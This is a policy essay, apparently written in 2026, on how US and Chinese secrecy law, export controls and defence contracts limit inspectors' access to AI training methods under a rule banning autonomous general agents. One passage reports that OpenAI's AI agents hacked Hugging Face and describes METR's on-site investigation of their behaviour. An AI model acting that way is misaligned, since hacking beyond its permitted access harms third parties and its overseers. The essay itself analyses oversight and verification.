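# National-Security Secrecy and the Inspection of AI Training

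## What inspectors need to see and what state secrecy changes

An inspector of AI training checks how a company or government agency made an AI model and whether it followed the rules. The inspector may be a regulator, a foreign or international body, or a private auditor. Such checks matter most to proposals for a tool-only rule, a law or agreement that permits narrow or non-autonomous AI systems but forbids developers to train autonomous general agents. These agents pursue goals across many kinds of task without a person directing each step. The training is better evidence than tests of the finished model, because a developer can remove a model's tools during a test.

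Training methods are also valuable, and a government may want to keep them from its rivals. A government that classifies a method or puts it under export control also decides who may lawfully inspect it. The US measures of 2026 restricted particular models, tests and cryptographic findings, but not training methods as such.

### One base model, two trainings

A training recipe is the full description of the data, algorithms, reward signals, training environments and settings a developer used to train a model, and the order in which it used them. Suppose a company makes two copies of a base model, a general language model that has not yet had any specialised training. It trains one copy to answer chemistry questions and the other to run a laboratory by itself. It trains both using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training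 software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Two published training runs come close to the two halves of this example, though they started from different base models. The one closest to the chemistry half produced ether0, which Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) describe in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*. They built it from a 24-billion-parameter model by the French company Mistral and trained it on 640,730 problems, such as proposing a molecule that fits a given formula. The model had no tools. It reasoned in text, and each attempt ended when it wrote one answer. In most of the training, it scored 1 if both the format and the answer were right and 0 otherwise.

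In *Openhagen Worlds*, Lorup (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model in simulated laboratories. Each episode starts with a scientist's brief containing a claim about a treatment, a table of the lab's own data, a quality-control log and a budget for new experiments. The model has up to seven tool calls to analyse the table, commit to a decision on the claim, design a replication and pay for it from the budget, analyse the new data and give a final decision. A program recomputes the statistics and scores the whole episode 1 or 0. After 16 rounds of updates, the model's success rate in simulated laboratories it had not encountered before rose from 22% to 72%.

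Lorup's run is a small example of agentic reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing multi-step tasks in an environment. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares this formally with training on single answers. When a model answers once, the task has length T = 1, and training maximises E[r(a)], the expected score of the answer a. An agent's task has T > 1. At each step t, the agent observes part of the world's state, s_t, and takes an action, a_t, which may be text or a tool call, and the world changes in response. Training then maximises E[Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t)], the expected sum of rewards over the whole episode, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

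The two runs use nearly the same learning algorithm. Both sample several attempts at the same problem and reinforce the ones that score above the group's average. An inspector who knew only the algorithm's name could not tell which model had become an agent.

Models that use a tool to answer a single question are a grey area. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes some researchers for calling this "multi-turn". A chemistry model that may consult a calculator once before replying would fall into this area, so a tool-only rule would need a stated cut-off.

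### Which records tell them apart

The more certain a verdict has to be, the more an inspector should see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to the leading companies and recommends giving their auditors access to training processes, compute allocation, governance records and staff. Six records are relevant to the narrower question of whether a given run trained an agent.

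Some of those records would also reveal algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from the American research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), defines these as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, for instance by making them cheaper to run or better at their tasks. Its examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, training models to check other models' answers, and discoveries about how to divide compute between model size and data. The definition excludes raw datasets, public machine-learning knowledge, and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a finished model).

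| Record | Chemistry model | Laboratory agent | Does it reveal an algorithmic insight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward definitions | A score for one answer | A score for a whole episode of analysis, experiment and decision | Often |
| Training environments | A bank of questions with answer checkers | Simulated laboratories that respond to the model's actions | Often, if the inspector reads the code; much less from a list of subjects |
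| Tool permissions | None | Data inspection, statistics, power calculations, a replication experiment | Seldom |
| Task length | One answer | Up to seven tool calls | Seldom |
| Logs of the model's actions | Reasoning, then an answer | Tool calls and results, in alternation | Sometimes, through the model's reasoning |
| Compute use | 384 H100 chips for four days in the last stage | One B200 chip for 9.4 hours | Totals seldom; a breakdown by stage can |

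Reward definitions are the most awkward of the six, because a reward can be the invention. *CM2* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, replaces the usual check on the final outcome with a checklist of small yes-or-no criteria for each turn. With that reward, an 8-billion-parameter model beat its counterpart trained on worked examples by 8 to 12 points on three tests of tool use. Anyone who reads that checklist learns much of the method. The inspector may not need to read it, though, since it could be enough to establish whether the score depends on a single answer or on a chain of actions.

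Environments are commercially sensitive because they can reveal a company's training priorities. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for the research group Epoch AI, describe an environment as the actions a model can take plus the surroundings that determine their effect, such as a file system or a copy of a shopping website. They found that AI companies build environments in-house partly to keep those priorities confidential, and that exclusive rights to a purchased environment cost roughly four to five times as much as shared use.

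Yet the list of environments is also the best evidence of generality, which matters as much as autonomy under a tool-only rule. Lorup's agent practised only on replication experiments and got no better at a related laboratory task, comparing two measurement methods (14% success before training, 13% after). It is autonomous within its episodes but very narrow, so a tool-only rule might well allow it. The rule would be less likely to allow an agent whose list also included web browsing, device control, software engineering and online shopping. *SENTINEL* (2026) names all four among the fields where researchers have already used agentic reinforcement learning.

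An inspector can learn a lot from a model's tool permissions, and sharing them discloses very little. Coscientist, an early system for automated chemistry, gave its language model four commands, which *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) lists as GOOGLE, PYTHON, DOCUMENTATION and EXPERIMENT. An inspector learns from the EXPERIMENT command that the model could start an experiment, while a competitor learns almost nothing. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes Coscientist as a set of tools around an existing model, GPT-4. The product's tool list is evidence of what the system can do now, not of what its developer rewarded during training, so the inspector also has to ask which tools were available then.

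Inspectors can use the logs to check everything else they are shown. For automated laboratories, *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) recommends recording the information the system used, the tools it called, the constraints it checked and the experiment it finally ran. Similar logs from a training run would quickly expose a false list of tools. Barber and Denain report that developers reuse successful attempts as training data, so companies have a reason to protect large collections of logs even when the logs contain no insight in RAND's sense.

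Compute is a poor guide to which training took place. The last stage of training for ether0, a chemistry model, used nearly 37,000 chip-hours, while Lorup's agent used fewer than ten, on a newer chip. The models differ in size, and neither figure includes the compute used to make the base model, but the gap is almost four-thousandfold and in the wrong direction, because an inspectorate that looked only at large runs would catch the chemistry model and miss the agent. Compute records are more useful for finding runs that nobody reported.

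Tool permissions and task length, the records that best distinguish an agent from a question-answerer, are among the least sensitive. But a developer can hand over an accurate tool list for the wrong run. To confirm that the list belongs to the model in question, someone probably has to look at the code and logs, which contain more sensitive insights. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that reasonable assurance requires a minimum level of access, below which an auditor can offer only limited assurance.

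### Trade secrets and state secrets

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because its owner keeps it confidential. Companies routinely withhold parts of their recipes. Lorup published the laboratory agent's settings down to the learning rate but withheld the exact data mixture of a separate training experiment in the same paper.

The owner of a trade secret can choose to show it to an inspector. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company share its most sensitive material on site, with a few members of the audit team, under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI did something similar in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It let two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research work on its premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent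 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with a statement that OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to the conclusions, except those noted in the text. According to The Decoder, METR has since asked for outside investigators to establish whether this sort of misbehaviour can be traced to specific reinforcement learning runs, which would require them to examine the training records.

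Classification, by contrast, is a government's formal decision that information is secret. A government can classify a company's work through several legal routes, including the terms of a contract. Anyone who wants to read that work, even a government official, then needs both a security clearance and a need to know. A clearance is the government's finding that a person may be trusted with classified information, and a need to know means that the person's duties require this particular information.

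Export control is a separate restriction that can apply even to unclassified information. Exporters need a government licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign places or persons. US law also covers deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. A company could therefore be free to explain a controlled recipe to an American auditor but need a licence to explain it to the auditor's Canadian colleague in the same room.

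Only the government can permit an inspector to see a training method covered by national-security secrecy. In *US v Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court held that the state secrets privilege belongs to the government and that a private party can neither claim nor waive it. That case concerned evidence in court, and *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) describes the privilege as a judge-made doctrine for civil litigation. The privilege does not by itself make it a crime to talk to an inspector. The laws on classified information and exports do, and they also leave permission to the government. A company therefore cannot release such a method to an inspector on its own authority, even if it invented the method and holds every copy, and its staff risk prosecution if they try. A confidentiality agreement with the inspector does not help, because the company has no power to consent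 to the disclosure.

An order from June 2026 suggests how little discretion a company has. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend all access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company cut off every customer to be sure of complying. The order covered access to the two models, not the recipes behind them. A similar order on a recipe would deny access to foreign inspectors and to foreign engineers who might explain it to them.

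This kind of secrecy restricts people more than files because people can carry insights in their heads. A company can keep model weights on a guarded server, and an inspector can test the model there and leave without them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that insights are harder to contain because they exist in code, documents, conversations and memory all at once. Participants in their workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. An inspector who understands a training method still knows it after leaving. From a security official's point of view, the only reliable control is limiting who learns the method, so every additional inspector adds risk.

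State secrecy most immediately limits who may inspect AI training. Classification excludes anyone without a clearance, however expert, and export control excludes foreign nationals unless the government grants a licence.

Inspectors who do get access may be unable to publish what they find. METR could publish its conclusions and mark the gaps, but a cleared inspector needs the government's permission to release anything that rests on classified material, and outsiders may not learn what standard the inspector applied. RUSI points to a precedent in the US executive order of June 2026 on testing models, which offers the government a voluntary preview of "covered models" before release and defines them by a classified threshold. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets out in published articles when its AI Office may demand information and evaluate a model.

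Undeclared programmes are the effect of secrecy that is hardest to notice. A government can classify a project's existence as well as its methods, which leaves the inspector with no site to visit and no run to ask about, even if every declared run is in perfect order. American courts have faced a similar problem. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), as Elsea and Liu recount, the Supreme Court held that judges cannot hear a suit whose very subject is a state secret. An inspectorate that relies on developers' own declarations would know less than those judges, since it would never learn that the project existed.

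## How to tell whether a training method is legally secret

As of early December 2026, no published American law, order or regulation classifies AI training methods as a category or puts the whole category under export control. A particular method can still be legally secret. The government might have classified it under the president's executive order on classified information, or required secrecy in a contract. If the developer applied for a patent, a defence agency could have had the application sealed. Export rules may stop the developer from explaining the method to foreigners. Congress could also pass an AI statute like the one that has kept nuclear weapons data secret since 1946, but it has not.

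An inspector told that a method is secret should check in order which of these routes applies. Each has its own paperwork and its own official who can give permission. If the developer cannot show that any of them applies, the method is probably an ordinary trade secret, and the developer is free to show it.

### Executive Order 13526

The general rules for classifying information come from President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order was still in force on 17 August 2026, when a notice from ISOO (2026), the National Archives office that oversees classification, set out new appeal procedures under it. In *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, ISOO's director describes the order as the source of the rules for Confidential, Secret and Top Secret information.

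An official can classify information under the order only if four conditions are met. The official must have the authority to classify. The information must be owned or controlled by the government, or have been produced by or for it. It must fall into one of the eight categories the order lists. And the official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

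Training methods would easily meet most of these conditions. One category covers scientific and technological matters relating to national security, another covers the capabilities of systems, and an official could readily describe the damage if a rival's military learned how to train better agents. Whether a method can be classified therefore depends on whether the government owns or controls it. The order includes this limit in its definition of "information", so knowledge that a company developed with its own money and keeps to itself is outside the classification system, however dangerous it might be.

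The order does not define "control". A lab that sells the military access to a finished model keeps control of its training method, but it probably gives up that control if it signs a contract letting an agency decide who may see the method. Cases between these two are open to argument, and a company that lost the argument could not sue based on the order alone, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

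The order also forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. The words "in order to" make this a test of motive. Under a tool-only rule, an agency could not lawfully classify a training log to hide a forbidden run. But if the same log would help a foreign military, the official has a proper reason to classify it, and the violation stays hidden too. The prohibition therefore gives an inspector little more than grounds for a complaint.

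Officials may not classify basic research unless it clearly relates to national security. This rule would probably protect a paper on why reinforcement learning becomes unstable over long tasks, but it would not protect a training recipe tuned for a targeting system. Most work at the leading companies falls between these examples, and government policy is making the connection to national security easier to argue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay".

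An official may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals something that the items do not reveal separately. A training recipe is such a compilation. Even if every component appears in a published paper, the list of components, their proportions and their order can still be classified, provided the government owns or controls the compilation.

An inspector can ask for the markings that a classified document must normally carry: its classification level, who classified it, the reason, and a date or event for declassification. By default, declassification comes after ten years, and the usual maximum is 25. An agency can withhold some of these markings if they would reveal a secret, but a developer that can't produce any of them, even to a cleared official, has a weak claim to secrecy.

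People who already have lawful access to information can challenge its classification and appeal to an interagency panel. An outsider cannot use that procedure but can request mandatory declassification review, which the Information Security Oversight Office describes as the main way for the public to prompt the release of classified information. The same panel hears the final appeals. An inspector could file such a request, though a review of old records is a poor substitute for observing a training run in progress.

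### Secrecy clauses in government contracts

Contracts matter because they turn a company's work into information produced for the government. When a contract involves classified work, the agency attaches a specification, usually on form DD 254, that lists which parts the contractor must protect and which classification guides to follow. The contractor's staff then apply the markings. Under the White House order, they don't need classification authority themselves if they follow an official's earlier decision or a guide.

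New discoveries are harder to deal with because no classification guide covers them yet. If a contractor's engineer develops something that seems to need classification, the company must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. During that time, nobody may show the method to an inspector, even though it has not been classified.

A contract can also require secrecy about unclassified information. The Defense Department's long-standing clause on disclosure of information forbids a contractor to release unclassified information about the contract without the contracting officer's approval. It makes exceptions for information that is already public and for some fundamental research. An inspector seeking information covered by this clause needs that approval, even with a security clearance.

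An inspector can ask for the contract, or at least its secrecy clauses and specification. Those clauses cover only the work that the contract describes, so working for the military does not make all of a company's training methods secret. A company with one defence contract may have dozens of training runs unrelated to it.

### Secrecy orders on patent applications

Patent law lets the government impose secrecy on inventions in which it has no property interest, which Executive Order 13526 does not. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 (in the U.S. Code as *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*), if the Commissioner of Patents thinks that publishing an application might harm national security, the commissioner shows it to the defence agencies. If one of them concludes that publication would be harmful, the commissioner must order the inventor to keep the invention secret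 and withhold the patent.

An order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed annually for as long as it finds that the national interest requires secrecy. Orders last longer during a war or a declared national emergency. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. An inventor who discloses the invention without consent can lose both the patent application and any claim for compensation, and a wilful breach carries up to two years in prison. Only the commissioner can consent to a disclosure, and only if the agencies behind the order agree, so an inspector would have to persuade both the commissioner and the agencies.

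The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024, the latest year in its table, up from 5,915 four years earlier. New orders rose from 125 in 2023 to 356 in 2024. Of the new orders in 2024, the largest group, 145, were of the type tied to export control, and 94 concerned classified material. "John Doe" orders, which apply to private inventors, totaled 76 from 2020 to 2023, and there were none in 2024.

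Nobody outside government can tell how many of the 6,471 concern AI, because the figures aren't broken down by subject. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in 2018 that the agencies had not released their criteria either.

For frontier training methods, this route is weak because it starts with a patent application. Some AI companies patent their designs, and Google holds a patent on the transformer. But a patent normally publishes the invention, so a lab that wants to keep its best training recipe from competitors has a strong reason not to file. If it never files, the patent office has nothing to seal. An inspector can settle the matter by asking whether the developer has ever included the method in an application.

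### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations are the most likely way for the government to restrict a privately developed training method at short notice. Unlike classification, they let a company explain a controlled method to any U.S. citizen or permanent resident.

The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, or for a few related activities such as repair. A recipe detailed enough for someone else to train the model fits this definition well, but a remark that a company uses reinforcement learning does not.

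Two exclusions then remove a great deal of AI research. One covers published technology, which is anything unclassified that its owner has made public without restricting further distribution, for instance on a website or at an open conference. The other covers research in science, engineering or mathematics that the researchers intend to publish and for which they have not accepted proprietary or national-security restrictions. This is called fundamental research. A university group writing up a new training method can therefore discuss it with foreign colleagues before the paper appears. A company that plans to keep its method private doesn't qualify for either exclusion.

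Even so, not all technology that the regulations cover needs a licence. Whether it does depends mainly on the Commerce Control List, which has no general entry for AI training methods. An unlisted method falls into a residual category called EAR99. Its owner can send it to most countries without a licence, though not to embargoed destinations or barred users. Methods specifically for weapons may fall under the State Department's stricter arms-export rules.

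In November 2018, the Commerce Department asked for comments on emerging technologies that it might control, and it listed reinforcement learning as an example. No general control followed, but in January 2020 the department imposed a temporary control on software specially designed to train neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial imagery. It later extended that control. This precedent shows that officials can write a control for training tools when the purpose is specific enough.

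The biggest attempt was the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which created a control category for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. The category would have covered only the weights that training produces, so neither removing it nor restoring it would change which training methods are controlled.

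If Commerce controlled a recipe, the deemed-export rule would treat its release to a foreign person as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a release must reveal the technology. In a 2016 rule, Commerce said that a brief look at an item is not necessarily enough, and neither is merely potential access.

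Commerce can require a licence for a named item without first amending its list, by sending one company a confidential notice called an is-informed letter. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was such a letter, and cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the letter's legal basis "novel and uncertain", chiefly because it is doubtful that a company releases any technology to someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code.

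That objection would be of little use to a company that received a letter about its training recipe, because explaining how to train a model plainly reveals technology. The company could still argue that the letter relied on the wrong rule. The essay makes this argument about the June letter, which cited a section about military-intelligence users from particular countries but applied it to all foreign nationals. On the question of release, though, the government would have a much stronger case for controlling a recipe than for controlling access to a chatbot.

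### A new statute like the Atomic Energy Act

American law already has one category of information that can be secret even if the government does not own it and no official has decided to classify it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created this category, called Restricted Data, which now covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Information that fits the definition is "born secret", as lawyers call it, meaning that it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, unless the government has removed it from the category. A physicist with no clearance and no government grant could, in theory, create Restricted Data.

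The leading example of the law's effect on private research is SILEX, a process that the Australian company Silex Systems developed to separate uranium isotopes with lasers. In June 2001 the US Department of Energy declared that certain "privately generated information" about the process was Restricted Data, apparently the first time it had publicly used the Act this way. The United States and Australia had already signed an agreement on how to handle the technology. Commercial work continued under security controls, and the company still owned its invention, but it could no longer decide alone who could learn how the process worked.

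SILEX shows what such a statute can do to a private company, but it does not establish any existing power over AI. The Act's wording clearly covers uranium enrichment, which is production of special nuclear material. A training recipe could contain Restricted Data only if its dataset included something like weapon designs, and then the designs would be secret, not the training method.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025), who both work at organisations concerned with the risks of advanced AI, recommend the Atomic Energy Act as a model for classifying dangerous AI research. They conclude that no agency has standing authority to classify such research and that Congress would have to provide it. Their reason is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic and political importance. They are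 right about privately owned research, but Executive Order 13526 gives the government enough authority to classify research that it owns or controls.

A law of this kind would be much harder to draft for AI. Nuclear secrecy has a fairly clear physical subject, whereas the techniques for training a dangerous agent overlap heavily with those for training a useful tool, and many are in textbooks. As Mark and Scher acknowledge, a country that learns how a bomb works also still needs uranium or plutonium, while the materials for AI are easier to get, so keeping the knowledge secret would be both more important and more difficult.

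The rule on foreign access is the part of any such bill that matters most to inspectors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 barred exchanges of Restricted Data with other nations, apart from some authorised ones, until enforceable international safeguards existed. The same rule in an AI law would be circular, because international safeguards on training would depend on foreign inspectors. The nuclear law offers a way around this by allowing the government to declassify data for purposes that include verifying arms-control treaties.

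The implementing rules might come with little warning. Agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and take public comments, but Mark and Scher expect that research classification could qualify for the exemptions for military and foreign affairs or for emergencies.

### The constitutional limits

A lab that wanted to publish its training method could argue that the First Amendment protects publication. Mark and Scher think the lab would have a good case, at least for the algorithms. Engineers write training algorithms in code that other people can read, discuss them with each other and learn similar ones at university, so the algorithms are a way for people to communicate ideas. The same argument would probably fail for model weights, which are just numbers for a machine to use. Even for the algorithms, a court might give less weight to a company's speech about its product than to a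 professor's.

Marking research as classified does not by itself stop anyone from publishing it. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the documents were already classified when the newspaper obtained them, and the question was whether a court could order it not to print them. Such an order is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. Mark and Scher argue that the government would have to show that publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". This test comes from a concurrence by Justice Stewart that only one other justice joined, not from the Court's unsigned opinion, to which they attribute it. It is therefore influential, but the Court as a whole did not adopt it as a rule.

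The government has met such a test once, in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), when a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from publishing an article that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge reasoned that a secret with enough destructive potential could endanger the right to life, and with it the right to speak. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, and no higher court ruled on whether the judge was right. The decision binds no other court because it came from a trial court.

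It is also not a very close precedent. Everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, saw no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI and thought a restraint would survive only with hard evidence. The damage from disclosing a training recipe might well be irreparable, but the government would have trouble showing that it was direct or immediate, because a reader would still have to find the computers, gather the data, run the training and then misuse the result.

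The other case that often comes up is *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and objected to needing a government licence to publish it. Mark and Scher wrongly describe the program as a tool for finding security flaws. A district court agreed that source code was speech. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint on scientific expression.

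The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion in September 1999, when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, the rehearing never took place, and the case eventually ended without a new ruling on the constitutional question. So the 1999 opinion is not binding anywhere, including in California, where most of the leading AI companies are, though a lawyer can still cite its reasoning. Mark and Scher also call the decision non-binding, but they mistakenly say this is because the government "withdrew the case" before the Supreme Court could consider it.

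A lab would do better to rely on *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it. That qualification matters for export controls, and Mark and Scher list several cases in which courts upheld restrictions on software because of its function. In one, a court allowed the prosecution of an engineer to proceed for illegally exporting nuclear reactor simulation software, despite the argument that code is speech.

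Unless a court finds that a licensing scheme is content-neutral, the scheme must also provide clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. A confidential is-informed letter seems unlikely to meet these requirements, especially as Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. But this is untested for training methods, and a company with a large business to protect may prefer to comply with the letter.

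These First Amendment protections would help an inspector less than they would help a lab. They protect someone who wants to speak, and perhaps a listener whom the speaker is willing to tell, so an inspector cannot use them to make a developer disclose a method it is content to keep secret. A developer can also sign away much of its protection. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's secrecy agreement and took his earnings from a book, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

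### A private recipe reused under a defence contract

Suppose that in January a private lab in California develops a new way of rewarding agents for tasks that take several days. It uses only its own money and tells nobody. In June the Defense Department hires the lab to train an agent that plans military supply routes, and the lab starts from the January method.

| Route | January: private recipe | After the June contract |
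|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | The government cannot classify it | The government can classify work done for the contract, but probably not the original recipe |
| Contract clauses | None | They cover the contract work, and sometimes unclassified facts about it |
| Patent secrecy order | Possible only if the lab files an application | The same, though the government may now have rights in new inventions |
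| Export control | Unlisted, with no licence needed for most countries | Unchanged for the original, with possible arms-export rules for a military version |
| A Restricted Data law for AI | None exists | None exists |

In the spring, the lab could show its whole recipe to a French auditor without asking anyone's permission. The Commerce Department could require permission by sending the lab an is-informed letter, but an American auditor could still continue. The government could not classify the recipe, even if every official who knew of it agreed that it was the country's most sensitive algorithmic insight.

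The June contract does not change this retroactively. The lab did not produce the January recipe for the government, and under defence procurement rules the government usually gets only limited rights in technical information that a company developed entirely at its own expense. But if the contract gave the Defense Department a veto over who may see the recipe, the department could plausibly argue that the recipe was under its control.

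The simulated supply network, the adjusted reward and the logs of the agent's attempts are classifiable because the lab produced them for the government. The link between the military agent and the January recipe it was developed from may be classifiable too, even if the recipe is not. The auditor might then be allowed to read the recipe but not to learn that it was connected to the defence project.

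The most serious problem arises when a lab uses what it learned on government work in its commercial models. Say that in August the lab's engineers, while working on the contract, discover that the agent learns twice as fast if the grader also scores its plans. Because they produced that improvement for the government, the government may classify it. If it does, and the same engineers use the improvement in the lab's next commercial model, part of that model's recipe is classified too. A civilian inspector can then no longer see the whole training run, even though it has no military purpose.

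A lab can prevent most of this by keeping a dated copy of the recipe from before the contract, using separate teams, and specifying in the contract who controls improvements. An inspector should ask for the dated copy first. Without it, nobody outside the project can tell which parts of the method were private in January, and the lab has an excuse to call all of it classified.

### How Chinese law differs

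China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, last revised in 2024, has no equivalent of the American ownership test. It defines state secrets as matters of national security and interests that, after a legal procedure, only a limited group of people may know for a limited time. The subjects it lists include science and technology. An authority could therefore designate a private company's training method a state secret without showing that the state paid for or controlled it. Chinese officials could classify the January recipe, which American officials could not.

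Chinese export law is closer to American law. The government publishes a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts, and a company needs a licence to transfer a restricted one abroad. In August 2020 the government added some AI technologies, including personalised recommendations based on data analysis and interactive interfaces such as speech recognition. Those entries describe applications rather than general training methods, but their wording is broad enough to include the training behind a recommendation system. China's Export Control Law of 2020 also covers transfers by Chinese citizens and organisations to foreign persons, much like the American rule on deemed exports. It also allows temporary controls of up to two years on unlisted items.

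An inspector would thus find it harder in China to argue that a private method cannot be a state secret. The inspector can at least check the catalogue, which is public, but the designation of a particular secret may not be public.

### What is in force now

The American measures of 2026 that come closest to training methods concern models. They include the letter to Anthropic, the executive order on voluntary previews, and the June memorandum on AI in national security. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that the memorandum directs agencies to protect frontier models from theft and from distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers.

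Some proposed bills have gone further than existing law. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have banned the export of AI technology and intellectual property to China. Its language was broad enough to cover training methods, though it did not single them out. The bill has not become law.

This account relies on public documents, but the government can use some of these powers in private. It does not publish patent secrecy orders or classified contracts. An is-informed letter goes to one company, and the public could read the June letter only after Bloomberg published it. A letter restricting one lab's training recipe could already exist. An inspector therefore has to ask each developer, preferably in writing, whether it has received a letter, order or contract term that limits who may see the method, and which official could lift the restriction.

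## How to judge whether a training method should be secret

Since 2024 several writers have argued that the US government should keep the most important AI training methods secret, through classification or something close to it. Some want the US to stay ahead of China, while others want to stop dangerous techniques from spreading at all. An inspector needs to know why a method is secret, because some reasons allow much more inspection than others.

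### The proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on the race to build artificial general intelligence. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets, with basically no background checks, and that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. He thought keeping those secrets could be worth as much to American labs as 10 to 100 times more compute. He estimated that only a few dozen people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough, so the lab could vet them, separate them from other teams and monitor them closely. He expected that researchers would need security clearances and secure rooms like those used by intelligence agencies as foreign espionage grew, and he thought this would be possible only with the government's help.

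He argued partly on safety grounds that a lead of one or two years would give American developers a reasonable margin to make their systems safe, while a lead of a month or two would force them to race. He answered the objection that security slows research by saying that it is better to work at 90% of full speed and keep the results than to have everything stolen. That comparison assumes that secrecy works and that almost everything leaks without it. His 24 months ended in June 2026 without any general classification of training methods.

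*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposed a more graduated system. Arnold, a political scientist who has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, would leave low-risk models unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish safety information, but the state would enforce secrecy about model weights and new algorithms. A new classification system would make high-risk models and the methods for building them state secrets.

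Arnold would sort models into these tiers by features such as autonomous decision-making, strategic planning and the ability to hold on to a goal under pressure. A tool-only rule would forbid models for having much the same features. If a country adopted both, the training runs most likely to break the rule would also be the most secret.

Mark and Scher's proposal for a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act targets research that would be dangerous in anyone's hands. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, worry about the theft of unreleased models but want the government to see more of them. They suggest security clearances for key staff and earlier testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's civilian tester of AI models.

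### Three aims that secrecy might serve

The most modest aim of secrecy is to keep a lead over a rival. The secret only has to last until the leader has moved on to a better method, and a leak may erase only part of the lead. This aim doesn't justify excluding all inspectors. A government worried about Chinese espionage can still admit its own regulator, and perhaps an ally's, if it trusts them to keep the secret.

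Keeping a dangerous method from everyone is much harder, because a single leak can undo the secrecy and the secret has to last as long as the danger. Even when nothing leaks, classification leaves the method with the government and its cleared contractors. Anyone who believes nobody can safely train a certain kind of agent should want a ban on training it, with secrecy as at most a supplement.

Secrecy could also help enforce such a ban. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that as algorithms improve, developers need less hardware to reach a given capability, so inspectors have to monitor more and more of the world's computers. It uses estimates of a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms and a 1.3-fold gain from cheaper hardware. Together these cut the cost of a given capability almost fourfold a year, so a forbidden model that costs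 $100 million to train today would cost less than $2 million in three years. Slowing the spread of algorithmic insights would keep violations expensive for longer.

But the inspectors enforcing the ban have to recognise the forbidden techniques, so a government with this aim has good reason to keep the techniques from most people, though not from the inspectorate.

### How much time a secret buys

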